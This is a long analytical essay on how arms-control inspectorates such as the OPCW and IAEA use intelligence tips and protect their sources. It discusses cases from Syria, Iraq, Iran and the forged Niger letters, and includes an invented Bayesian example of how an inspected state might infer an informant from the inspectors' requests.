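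If somebody has already used a chemical weapon, a member can also ask for an investigation as part of a request for help, or the director-general can start one, and inspectors can leave within 24 hours (International Peace Institute, 2017). In Ukraine's case, the samples and witnesses are in the country making the complaint. Britain evidently didn't mind being known as an accuser. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, it openly accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

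Governments don't publish their reasons for not requesting an inspection, so any ranking of these explanations is partly guesswork. In most cases of suspected use, they probably made no request because they had easier routes. That doesn't explain as well why nobody has challenged a hidden factory or stockpile, because asking privately gives the owner time to move things. In those cases, the fear of finding nothing seems to matter at least as much as the fear of exposing a source.

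### The quieter route in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. That September the Executive Council told the OPCW's staff to inspect the sites Syria declared. They were also to inspect any other site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the director-general thought this unwarranted. A member could identify a site without making the formal request that a challenge inspection requires, and the OPCW could then raise the matter with Syria as its own concern.

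From 2014 a small Declaration Assessment Team compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents, interviews and information from other governments. When the team found a mismatch, it asked Syria to explain, and the OPCW reported the mismatch to its members. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW director-general's monthly report for May, describes these as gaps, discrepancies and inconsistencies that the OPCW's own staff had uncovered, but does not mention whether any government had first pointed them out. Syria and the OPCW had resolved seven of the 26 such issues since 2014.

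Syria had declared a production plant but said it had never made weapons there. In 2020 the OPCW concluded from material its team had gathered that the plant had produced nerve agent or filled weapons with it. The OPCW could present that conclusion to Syria using its own evidence. The Assad government denied hiding anything, and from 2021 it refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which delayed consultations for more than two years.

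A separate group, the Investigation and Identification Team, had the more contentious job of identifying who had carried out chemical attacks. The members created it in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Its reports refer to information from member states without saying which state provided what. The team asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular party was responsible, a standard lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt and common in international inquiries. To meet this standard, it looked for agreement between different kinds of evidence and didn't base a finding on one government's claims alone.

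In its first report, in April 2020, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Impurities in the sarin pointed to the production method used for Syria's own stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled when Syria gave it up. Fragments on the ground matched a type of Syrian bomb, and witnesses and flight information placed Syrian aircraft overhead. A member state may have supplied some of the flight information, but a reader who discounted it would still have the chemical evidence and the fragments.

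Syria refused to deal with the team. Russia argued that only the UN Security Council could assign blame for such attacks, and that the 2018 vote had given the OPCW a power its founding treaty didn't contain. Both governments complained that the team never visited the scene and relied on Assad's enemies, including hostile governments whose claims nobody else could examine. The last complaint has some merit for any passage that rests mainly on a government's information. The team's distance from the scene was also a weakness, which Syria made worse by refusing to cooperate. But in 2024 the team blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on the Syrian town of Marea, which shows that it didn't simply follow Western accusations.

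The findings had consequences even though the sources stayed anonymous. After the Ltamenah report, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and weapons behind the attacks. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Israel bombed sites in Syria where it suspected chemical weapons remained within days of Assad's fall in December 2024. Israel has never ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it couldn't have requested a challenge inspection, but it could have shared what it knew with the OPCW. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, warned that air strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence.

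Inspectors began visiting sites in Syria in March 2025 at the new government's invitation. Besides the 26 locations that Assad had declared, they had a list of more than 100 possibly involved in the chemical weapons programme. *OPCW Says More Than 100 Chemical Sites Remain in Syria* (Rozei, 2025) quotes Arias, who named Syria's own declaration and the work of the Declaration Assessment Team among the list's sources. According to The New Arab, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, the list also drew on outside researchers, charities and intelligence from member states. The OPCW's monthly report attributes it only to "information available to the Secretariat", a phrase that does not reveal that any government helped.

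Mixing the sources protects the suppliers quite well, because anyone who reads that the OPCW suspects 100 places can't tell which were identified by spies and which by researchers. It also prevents outsiders from working out how often the intelligence was right.

Inspectors had visited 19 locations by January 2026, four of which Assad had declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). By late May the total was more than 20, so they had not yet visited most of the sites on the list. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports Syria's own count as 32 visits, which may include repeat visits to the same place. The OPCW had withdrawn its staff for some weeks that spring because of fighting in the region.

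The early results were mixed. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors thought at least four of the places they visited might be ones Syria should have declared.

In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in the centre and north of the country, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reports that some of the munitions resembled those used at Ghouta and Ltamenah. That fits the team's conclusions from 2020, although finding similar munitions in storage doesn't show who dropped a bomb nine years earlier.

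In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agent, empty munitions and two storage sites. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* also reports that the Council restored Syria's rights in July, and that Syria's ambassador complained that Israeli attacks had at times halted the work. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria's foreign minister said in the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* that the country had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October. Ibrahim's (2026) report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, adds that in early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

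Arias said the finds in May confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information. Unnamed states had helped to build up a general suspicion of this over a decade, and the finds support it. They don't show that any particular tip was correct, because the new government's documents and former weapons experts could have led inspectors to the same buildings.

In June, Russia's delegate objected to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that in September Russia's ambassador told the Security Council he had "reasonable doubts" about the findings and wanted "clear, verifiable evidence". The new Syrian government has an interest in blaming the old one, and it controls the sites. But inspectors found the bombs themselves, so accepting that they existed doesn't require trusting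 an anonymous government.

### "A Member State"

The UN Security Council's sanctions panels, small groups of experts who report on how countries evade sanctions, use the phrase "according to a Member State" to cite a government without naming it. In early 2022 the panel on North Korea used it when reporting that North Korean hackers had stolen more than $50 million from at least three cryptocurrency exchanges between 2020 and mid-2021. The panel also cited a much larger estimate and named its source, Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

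In its 2006 guidelines, a Security Council working group advised panels to rely on documents they can verify and on their experts' own observations. Where that isn't possible, panels should look for several independent sources. They should also give those they accuse a chance to reply. A panel can withhold a source's name if publishing it would put somebody in danger. Readers can therefore infer from "according to a Member State" that a government wanted to stay anonymous and that the panel is passing on its claim without vouching for it. The OPCW's phrase about available information is vaguer and presents the suspicion as the OPCW's own.

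Leaving a supplier's name out of a report hides it from the public, but other member states may still know it, as China and Libya did when the IAEA's board saw the American photographs of Yongbyon. The North Korea panel had eight experts, including one Chinese, one Russian and one American, and an expert who worked on the hacking passage could have learned who supplied the information. Russia, a close ally of Syria, sat on the OPCW's Executive Council for much of the war. If the OPCW had named its suppliers to the Council in confidence, Russia could have told Syria the same day. Russian officers also tried to break into the OPCW's network in 2018.

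The source of intelligence is hardest to hide from the inspected state. North Korea could narrow down the source by guessing that few governments were able to follow stolen cryptocurrency through dozens of accounts. Being identified does the United States little harm, since North Korea assumes that Americans are watching anyway. A small neighbour of the accused state, with trade to lose and a weak military, has more reason to worry about being identified.

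## What the choice of site tells the inspected state

When inspectors from Vienna ask to see a factory's Hall 4, the managers will tell the security police, who will want to know what drew the inspectors' attention to that hall.

Governments sometimes ask in public what prompted an inspection. On 17 September 2012 Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA's annual conference that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow a month earlier. He said an IAEA inspector had asked to make an unannounced visit the morning after the explosion. "Does this visit have any connection to that detonation?" he asked, according to DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012). The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site* reports that he then asked who except an inspector could have got inside so quickly to record the failures.

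His argument was weak. The Iran Primer noted that nobody had verified the explosions and that the IAEA's report of 30 August mentioned no damage. Unannounced inspectors will also sometimes arrive just after an incident by chance. If they came on two random days a month, about one incident in fifteen would happen on the day before a visit. But bad reasoning by the police protects neither an informant nor his colleagues who have disclosed nothing.

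Iraq was more methodical. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, said the Iraqi security services mainly aimed "to understand how we operated" and to adjust their responses. As Silverman (2002) reported in *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics*, they kept profiles of the inspectors and their expertise, followed their travel long before they reached Iraq, and spied on the planning of inspections. The profiles were useful because UNSCOM built each team for a particular job. In Ritter and Sutterlin (1998), *Yale-UN Oral History*, Scott Ritter describes asking whether a site would have computers or documents and choosing specialists to match. If two centrifuge experts and a technical translator arrived, the security services could guess a good deal about the site before anyone named it.

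A state may try to identify the inspectors' sources even if it has nothing to hide. *The source Duelfer didn't quote*, an opinion piece in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, relays the account of an Iraqi intelligence officer whose office intercepted the inspectors' messages and recruited spies among them. He denied that the purpose was to hide weapons, and said he wanted to find out why the UN rejected Iraq's story and whether the inspectors had other aims. He had an obvious reason to say so, but any government would like to know who is informing on it.

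Other governments draw conclusions too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Russian diplomats had for several years used the phrase "intelligence-driven" when objecting to the IAEA's methods in Iran.

### How a request shortens the list

The possible sources are every person, telephone line and camera that could have supplied what the inspectors appear to know. A request to inspect a site shortens this list, because the inspected state can rule out any source that couldn't have prompted it.

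Suppose a pump factory employs 400 people. Forty of them know that something unusual is going on in Hall 4, twelve know that it involves centrifuges, and six heard the director give the June deadline. Inspectors could reasonably ask to tour the factory, and the source could then be any of the 400 employees or a satellite. They could just as reasonably ask to see Hall 4, which would narrow the suspects to the forty, or ask about centrifuges there, which would narrow them to the twelve. If they asked whether the work would finish by June, also a reasonable question, the police could start with the six who heard the deadline.

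The timing of a request can also help the state identify the source. If the request arrives nine days after the director's meeting, the police will look first at people who learned about the hall that week. Anyone who has known about it for two years will seem a less likely source, though he may have been slow to report it.

Several requests together can reveal more about a source than any one of them. Suppose that in the autumn the inspectors ask about a second workshop, which only nine people knew about, and that just two of those nine also knew about Hall 4. Neither request alone would identify the engineer, but together they leave only two suspects. The inspectorate can't easily guard against this, because it usually doesn't know which tips came from the same person, but the supplier state does. This is a good reason for Blix's practice of letting suppliers object before inspectors used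 a tip, and it means a supplier should check each new request against the earlier ones based on the same source.

### A worked example

The police can't usually rule sources out completely, so they have to work with probabilities. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

The frequency converters are in a locked storeroom at the back of Hall 4. The police think that the inspectors' tip came from a satellite, an intercepted telephone call or an agent inside the factory, and they start by giving each a probability of one third. They then ask how likely the inspectors would have been to make this particular request if the tip had come from each source. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers:

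new probability of a source = (starting probability × chance of the request given that source) ÷ (the sum of these products for all the sources)

Suppose the inspectors ask to inspect the building. A satellite could have shown the new power line, a caller might well have mentioned the hall, and an agent would know about it.

| Source | Starting probability | Chance of this request | Product | Product ÷ 0.800 |
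|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 38% |
| Intercept | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 29% |
| Agent | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 33% |

The products add up to 0.800, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The police have learned almost nothing from the request, because they would expect inspectors to ask for the building whatever the source was. They have no more reason to suspect an agent than before.

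Suppose the inspectors ask for the storeroom. No satellite can see through the roof, though an analyst might guess. A caller would be less likely to mention one room than the whole hall.

| Source | Starting probability | Chance of this request | Product | Product ÷ 0.307 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 2% |
| Intercept | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 33% |
| Agent | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 65% |

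The probability of an agent has risen from 33 to 65 per cent. Inspectors therefore have to trade precision against concealment. If they go straight to the storeroom, they will probably find the converters, but the police will probably start questioning everyone who had a key.

The result depends heavily on what the police believed beforehand. If they already thought there was an 80 per cent chance that someone was tapping their telephones, and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other sources, the request for the storeroom would raise the probability of an agent only to about 20 per cent. They would still mostly blame the telephones. The supplier can rarely know what the inspected state already believes, so it can't rely on those beliefs to hide its source.

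The same rule applies to the supplier's identity. Suppose four states might have passed on the tip and the police give each a probability of 25 per cent. If all four could have known about the storeroom, and a tip from any one of them would have led to the request with a probability of 0.6, the product for each is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The four products total 0.60, and 0.15 ÷ 0.60 is 25 per cent, so the request does not change the police's estimate for any of the states.

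If only one of the four could have known, its product is still 0.15 but the others' are zero, so the total is 0.15 and that state's probability is 100 per cent. In practice the police would allow for being wrong about what the other three can do. If they give each a chance of 0.02, those products are 0.005 each and the total is 0.165. The capable state then has a probability of 91 per cent and the others 3 per cent each.

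Even with four equally likely suppliers, the police still think it 65 per cent likely that somebody in the factory talked to a government.

### Four harder cases

Some evidence can only come from a few people. Blix (2003), in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, said that intelligence had led UNMOVIC to a private home in Iraq, where inspectors found documents mainly about laser enrichment of uranium. A satellite can't see papers in a house. Presumably only the household, a few colleagues and whoever had told the owner to keep the papers there could have known about them. Blix named neither the supplier nor the source, but his public statement confirmed to Iraq that there had been a tip. Had he not said so, Iraq might have wondered whether the inspectors had picked the house from their own files, which could already have contained the owner's name. When he spoke, the inspectors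 already had the documents, and he may have judged that Iraq had worked out that someone had tipped them off.

A site that anyone can see in commercial satellite pictures ought to be much safer to ask about, because the police have to consider a fourth possibility, that the inspectors found it themselves without a tip. If all four explanations start out equally likely, and inspectors working from commercial pictures would ask for the building with a chance of 0.5, a request for the building now leaves a 28 per cent probability that an agent was the source, down from 33 per cent. The pictures would be nearly useless for finding the storeroom. If the chance that inspectors using them would ask for it is perhaps 0.01, the probability of an agent stays at about 65 per cent. An alternative explanation protects a source only if it could account for a request as precise as the one the inspectors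 made.

The fact that a building is visible doesn't explain why inspectors noticed it. A country may have ten thousand factory roofs, and the police will wonder why anybody bought a picture of this one. A source is better protected when the tip concerns a place inspectors would have visited anyway. Blix said a munitions depot in Colin Powell's presentation was a declared site that Iraq would certainly have expected inspectors to visit. A team could have gone there the morning after a tip without giving Iraq much reason to suspect one.

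When several intelligence services share a tip, the supplier is harder to identify, as in the four-state calculation, but the source may not be. If five governments know about the storeroom because the CIA told the other four, the information still comes from one engineer, and more people can now expose him. Sharing protects the source only when the services learned the fact separately, for example if one had an agent and another tapped the telephone.

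The last case is a site that turns out to be empty, which can still help the inspected state identify the source. Suppose the managers moved the converters to another building last Friday and the inspectors come to the storeroom on Monday. The source evidently knew where the converters had been but didn't know about the move. That may clear the people who carried the crates and leave only those who were away under suspicion. A suspicious police service could also test for a source deliberately, by telling three employees about three different rooms and waiting to see which one the inspectors visit. This reasoning is based on how informants' knowledge goes out of date, not on a known inspection.

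UNSCOM had ways to make an empty site harder for Iraq to interpret. Ritter said that it sometimes went to places where it knew there was nothing, to compare Iraq's reaction there with its reactions elsewhere. When his teams caught Iraq hiding something, they sometimes kept quiet so that Iraq wouldn't know they had noticed. After a few such visits, Iraq couldn't be sure that an empty building meant a bad tip. But this hurt UNSCOM's credibility. In September 1998 Iraq complained that the 28 inspections Ritter had taken part in had found no hidden weapons or components at any of 475 sites. Ritter replied that guards had kept his teams out of some sites at gunpoint and had cleared others while the inspectors waited outside. He had resigned that August and was hardly neutral, but deliberate visits to empty buildings understandably made Iraq's complaint sound more convincing.

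### What inspectors can do, and what it costs

The best protection for a source is usually a second reason for the visit, one that would justify it without the tip. UNSCOM and the IAEA had a method that produced many such reasons. By Ritter's account, IAEA official Gary Dillon had analysts search aerial photographs for "capable sites", places that Iraq hadn't listed but that looked capable of doing something of interest. Inspectors then visited to see whether they belonged on the list. A pump factory with a new power line could easily have qualified.

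UNMOVIC had more material to work with. It bought commercial satellite pictures sharp enough to show objects about 60 centimetres across, and according to its own history, these helped it decide which sites to visit first. The Washington Institute adds that the inspectors had an archive of 14,000 pictures for comparison, and that an American firm had found them about 100,000 media reports on Iraq or its weapons. Fewer than one in a hundred of the reports were relevant, but that could still mean hundreds of possible reasons to visit a site.

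A public accusation gives inspectors an even better second reason to request a site. Bellona recounts that an Iranian exile group disclosed the enrichment plant at Natanz before the head of the IAEA visited it in February 2003. By then, a request to see Natanz did not reveal any particular government as the source. Inspectors should still be careful, because an intelligence service that wants cover for its tip could feed the same claim to exiles or a newspaper.

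Ritter also arranged a second ground with a supplier in advance. In late 1994 Israeli officials told him they needed an excuse for helping UNSCOM, because their political masters were reluctant. He suggested that UNSCOM bring its U-2 photographs to Israel, where Israeli analysts would study them with him. Israel could then use whatever the analysts pointed out as the occasion for releasing other information. The excuse was meant for Israeli politicians, but the arrangement would also leave inspectors with a photograph of their own that showed a reason to visit, which they could have used with Iraq.

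Finding a second ground for a visit takes time, and sometimes there isn't one. A second ground may also be less precise than the tip. If the pictures justify a visit to the pump works but not to the storeroom, inspectors who go directly to the storeroom reveal that they have other information. An inspectorate shouldn't invent a reason, since a state that catches it lying once can cite the lie against every later request.

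A second reason for visiting a site hides the intelligence behind the choice better when inspections are common. UNMOVIC counted 731 inspections by its teams between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, at 411 sites, of which 88 were new to the inspectors. That is between five and six new sites a week, so one more would not have stood out much. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would stand out far more, because no state has ever requested one.

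Secrecy inside an inspectorate can make it harder for planners to judge what a visit will tell the inspected state. UNSCOM's teams found it hard to keep their destinations secret while sharing vehicles, medics and translators. Sometimes two teams arrived at the same site at once, and sometimes a team set off for what it thought was a new site and found that colleagues inspected it regularly. Iraq might have taken such a visit for routine, but the planners couldn't have counted on that because they didn't know about their colleagues' inspections.

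Inspectors can also ask for a wider area. The case for using this to hide a tip rests on reasoning, while the harm from losing surprise is well documented. If the team asks for the whole pump works and reaches the storeroom as one of sixty rooms, the police are roughly back in the position shown in the first table. But the managers know from the first minute that somebody is coming. Ritter said that Iraq had a standard procedure for clearing material out of a site in fifteen minutes. Frequency converters would fit in a lorry and might well be gone by evening, but the concrete bases in Hall 4 would still be there. A wide request therefore risks little when the evidence is too heavy to move and a great deal when it is a box of papers. Inspectors can recover some surprise by visiting the rooms in random order, with guards on the exits if the rules allow it.

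Waiting helps protect the source because more people learn the secret. If twelve people know about the centrifuges in March and forty know in June, when the installation crew has arrived, each person's share of suspicion, divided evenly, falls from about 8 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Waiting also breaks the link between the request and the director's meeting. But the work goes on meanwhile, and the evidence may move for unrelated reasons. Waiting is much worse if the state knows the inspectors are coming. Before an inspection in March 1998, Iraq had more than six weeks' warning of the kinds of site the teams wanted to see. Aerial pictures showed trucks pouring out, Ritter said, and the teams found the sites empty.

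Finally, the inspectorate can decline to act. A tip can be used only once, and the inspected state gets better at hiding each time the inspectorate uses one. A former UNSCOM official wrote in Dawn that as the years went on "we used up all our good intelligence" while the Iraqis learned counter-measures. That is a reason to save a well-placed source for something that matters, but a poor one if Hall 4 is what matters, because if the inspectorate waits, the engineer will be safe but the centrifuges will be running in July.

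## Whether a finding can stand when its source is withheld

A state that can't see the evidence against it will usually complain that it can't defend itself. Syria complained of this at the OPCW, and Iran has made the same complaint in Vienna for almost twenty years. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. An accused state must be able to answer the evidence against it.
2. It can't answer evidence that it isn't allowed to see.
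3. So a finding that rests on such evidence is unfair, unreliable or both.

Whether a government can answer an accusation without seeing the evidence depends on the accusation. If inspectors say there are centrifuges in Hall 4 and the hall really contains pumps, the government can let them in to look. It doesn't need to read the CIA's report to do so. But if inspectors say that six officials met twenty years ago to plan a warhead, an innocent government has nothing comparable to show them. It can only challenge the evidence, so it will want to know who took the minutes and what they were written on. The IAEA's longest dispute with Iran was largely about letters, slides and drawings.

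### The papers on Iranian weapons work

In 2004 American intelligence obtained a collection of Iranian documents, reportedly on a laptop. American officials showed some of it to senior IAEA staff in July 2005. IAEA (2011) described the collection as more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings about three projects. One, "green salt", was a plan to make uranium compounds outside Iran's declared programme. Another tested high explosives and fast detonators, and the third redesigned the nose of the Shahab-3 missile for a new payload. The agency called these projects the "alleged studies" and attributed the information only to "a Member State", though Iran openly named the United States.

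Iran first saw the papers in early 2008, and only on a screen. That June, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, explained that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, 2008). According to the Iranian account in *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, published by Iran Watch, an agency official gave Iran a list of the documents but said Washington would not let the agency hand them over.

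Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page presentation. Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", pointing mainly to defects in form and format. It said it couldn't prove the forgery without copies.

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, its September 2008 report to the board, the IAEA regretted that it couldn't give Iran copies of the intelligence documents. But it considered them too detailed to dismiss, especially as Iran had admitted that parts of them were accurate. It asked Iran to mark which passages were true and which were invented. It also asked to see original contracts, interview people named in the documents, and visit three civilian workshops. Iran had agreed to none of this by the time of the report.

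ElBaradei urged the suppliers to let him share the documents. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, asked reporters how anyone could question a country "without giving authentic documents", according to Space Daily.

### What Iran could answer from a screen

Iran answered one document in the collection quite well, a copy of a May 2003 letter involving an Iranian engineering company, Kimia Maadan. The letter had nothing to do with green salt, but someone had written notes on the copy that mentioned people who appeared elsewhere in the alleged studies. IPS, a news agency whose reporting was critical of the case against Iran, reported that Iran showed inspectors the original in January 2008 and that it had no notes on it. According to Soltanieh, the head of the IAEA team accepted that the original was genuine.

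The absence of notes on the original letter doesn't prove that a forger added them, because an official could have written them on an office copy. But the agency learned more about the letter by showing it to Iran. The best argument for letting an accused state respond is that it often has the records needed to check a document, and this holds even if fairness is set aside.

Viewing a document on a screen helps much less with forensic questions, because an expert can't test paper or ink, and a file may have lost its history when somebody copied it. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) stressed that the papers lacked security markings. A forger might have forgotten them, but a supplier might also have removed them to hide which office its copy came from. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) pointed out that governments degrade evidence before they share it,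 which makes it harder to authenticate. Sanitisation therefore creates a problem for the inspectorate as well as for the accused, because the agency's own staff may be unable to tell a forged document from a genuine one that somebody has edited.

Iran and the agency were each asking the other to accept a claim without seeing all the evidence for it. Iran said it couldn't answer some of the questions without revealing details of its conventional missiles. The agency offered to discuss ways to protect those details, much as chemical inspectors let a factory cover unrelated equipment.

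The burden of proof is less clear than either side suggested. Unlike a criminal defendant, who can stay silent, a state with a safeguards agreement has promised to declare its nuclear material and explain discrepancies. This makes it easier to reject the demand that a state see all the evidence before it answers any question. But a drawing of a missile nose isn't nuclear material, and the agency asked for much of the help it wanted as "transparency measures", which by its own account went beyond the formal requirements of Iran's agreement. It relied instead on the Security Council's demand that Iran provide that help. Iran's duty to respond therefore came more from the Council than from the safeguards agreement.

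### Ten more states

By 2009 the agency also had critics who thought it was too cautious, and press reports claimed that it was keeping evidence against Iran from its board. The agency replied that it had told the board about all the third-party information that its staff had vetted and corroborated and that the suppliers had authorised it to share with Iran (IAEA 2009). This rule is fairly good for an accused state, because the board doesn't hear accusations that the state hasn't heard. The agency also admitted that it had "limited means" to establish independently whether such information was true.

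IPS's *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009) described a deep division within the agency between Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards, who supported the documents, and colleagues who doubted them. That September, ElBaradei (2009) told the board that their authenticity was still among the most difficult and important open questions. The agency's statement *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009), issued the same month, said it had no concrete proof of an Iranian weapons programme, past or present.

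ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, published the agency's case in November 2011, in an annex to his report on Iran. By then more than ten member states had added information to the original collection. Their information included financial records, travel by people said to be involved, attempted purchases, and papers on safety arrangements and the manufacture of explosive parts. The IAEA had also used satellite pictures, its own inspections and interviews, including one in 2007 with a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. It had questioned the state that provided the original papers about its forensic tests and its sources. It found that the information was consistent on technical content, people and organisations, and dates, and judged it "overall, credible".

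The weight of reports from "more than ten" governments depends on how many separate origins they had. Suppose a board member begins with even odds that the weapons programme was real, and thinks each report is three times as likely to appear if the programme was real as if it wasn't. After *n* independent reports, the odds in favour are 3ⁿ to 1. Two reports make them 9 to 1, and ten make them 59,049 to 1. If all ten governments got their information from the same exile, the odds stay at 3 to 1. The agency described its sources as independent and probably knew more about their origins than it could publish, so the board member had to take its word that they were independent.

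Consistency has a similar weakness as evidence. Information about a large explosives experiment gave dimensions that matched the payload space in the missile drawings. The match is strong evidence if the two came from people who had never seen each other's papers, but a forger who had the drawings could have quickly made up dimensions to fit them.

Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had led IAEA inspections in Iraq, criticized the annex on technical grounds. He argued that most of it concerned work before 2004, which the agency had known about for years. He said the evidence for later work was thin, and that outsiders couldn't judge it because the annex attributed it to unnamed states. He also pointed out that the agency had encountered forged documents before, in Iraq. Tariq Rauf, a former head of the agency's office for verification and security policy, objects on principle.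 In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, he argued that inspectors can use intelligence as grounds for a question, but can't verify it independently and need other evidence before they go further. He also described suppliers who tell the agency to investigate but forbid it to name them or share their information with the accused.

The agency's defenders can point out that the annex set out why the agency was concerned and asked Iran to explain, without finding a breach of the safeguards agreement. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA on the Application of Safeguards* praised the "painstaking effort" behind the annex and the technical briefing that the agency gave to member states. The defenders' best point is that Iran had confirmed some of the contents. In 2008 it told the agency that it had developed fast detonators of the kind that the papers described, for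 civilian and conventional military use. The IAEA accepted that such uses existed, "albeit few", but Iran never explained what it needed the detonators for. A forger could still have built a false story around true facts, but would have needed to know them.

Inspectors can often verify part of a tip and still be unable to confirm the part that matters most, so Rauf's claim that intelligence can't be verified seems too strong. A member state told the agency that a foreign explosives expert had helped Iran. The agency confirmed by several routes, including speaking to the expert, that he had worked there, but he had a civilian explanation for it (making tiny industrial diamonds with explosives).

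### Closed in 2015, reopened in 2018

In July 2015, on the day Iran reached its nuclear agreement with six powers, it agreed with the agency to settle the old questions by the end of the year. Iran supplied written explanations in August, and the agency sent questions about them in September. The two sides met several times, and inspectors visited places that interested them.

Iran denied ever having had a coordinated weapons programme. But according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran confirmed a significant proportion of what the agency had learned about the organisations involved. The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards but not as part of a coordinated effort. The IAEA Bulletin reported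 that Amano told the board the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain relevant skills. He had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. The board then closed its consideration of the matter.

Both sides could find support in this. The agency kept its main conclusion about the years before 2004, but its earlier warning that work "may still be ongoing" didn't hold up, and this was roughly where Kelley had thought the evidence weakest. The IAEA also judged the green salt process design technically flawed and worse than the one in Iran's declared programme. A sceptic could take the flaws as a sign of a forger who didn't know chemistry, but they would also fit a small company that wasn't allowed to consult the national laboratories. The agency seems to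 have treated the design as real but poor.

In 2018 Israel shared with the agency the archive that Israeli agents had stolen in Tehran. The archive supported the earlier papers, but anyone who suspected Israel of forging them was unlikely to trust more documents from Israel. The agency avoided much of the argument over forgery by reopening the matter as a question about undeclared uranium, which Iran's safeguards agreement plainly covered. In its 2020 reports, the agency asked for access to two sites without mentioning the archive.

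In *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020), Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, report Iran's reply that forwarding papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services created no obligation to consider the request. They add that Iran wanted specific reasons. That demand had some basis, because the Additional Protocol requires a request for access to state reasons. But the agency can give a reason, such as signs of uranium processing at a particular address, without saying who provided the address, and the protocol doesn't entitle the state to know. In June 2020 the board called on Iran to grant access, in its first vote on a safeguards resolution in almost ten years. Russia and China voted against it, and seven countries abstained.

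Nearly every finding in this field began with a tip, but the objection that findings based on withheld evidence are unreliable has force only against those that cannot stand without the tip. The uranium particles from Turquzabad and the other sites would still need explaining if every Israeli document were removed from the file. Most of the details in the 2011 annex, however, could not stand without the alleged studies papers, which the IAEA itself gave as their source.

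### The Niger letters

The agency has also shown that it can reject documents from a powerful supplier. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to Britain, Saddam Hussein had recently sought uranium in Africa. American officials had letters in which Niger appeared to agree to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium a year. They gave copies to the IAEA in early February, with a note that they couldn't confirm the reports and had doubts about some of the claims.

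Jacques Baute, a French physicist who led the agency's nuclear inspections in Iraq, found serious mistakes in the documents within a few hours, using an ordinary internet search. One letter from October 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from Niger's president, cited the constitution of 1965, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999. His staff also questioned Iraq about its dealings with Niger and obtained genuine letters from Niger's government. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had compared the "form, format, contents and signature" of the documents with those letters and had concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were not authentic.

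So an inspectorate can protect an accused state from false evidence even when the supplier is about to go to war over it. It needs little help from the accused, whose denials nobody would have believed in 2003. The agency had no stake in the American case and needed no secret source to prove the forgery. ElBaradei could explain in public how his staff had reached their conclusion because none of the checks exposed anyone, though the war still began thirteen days later.

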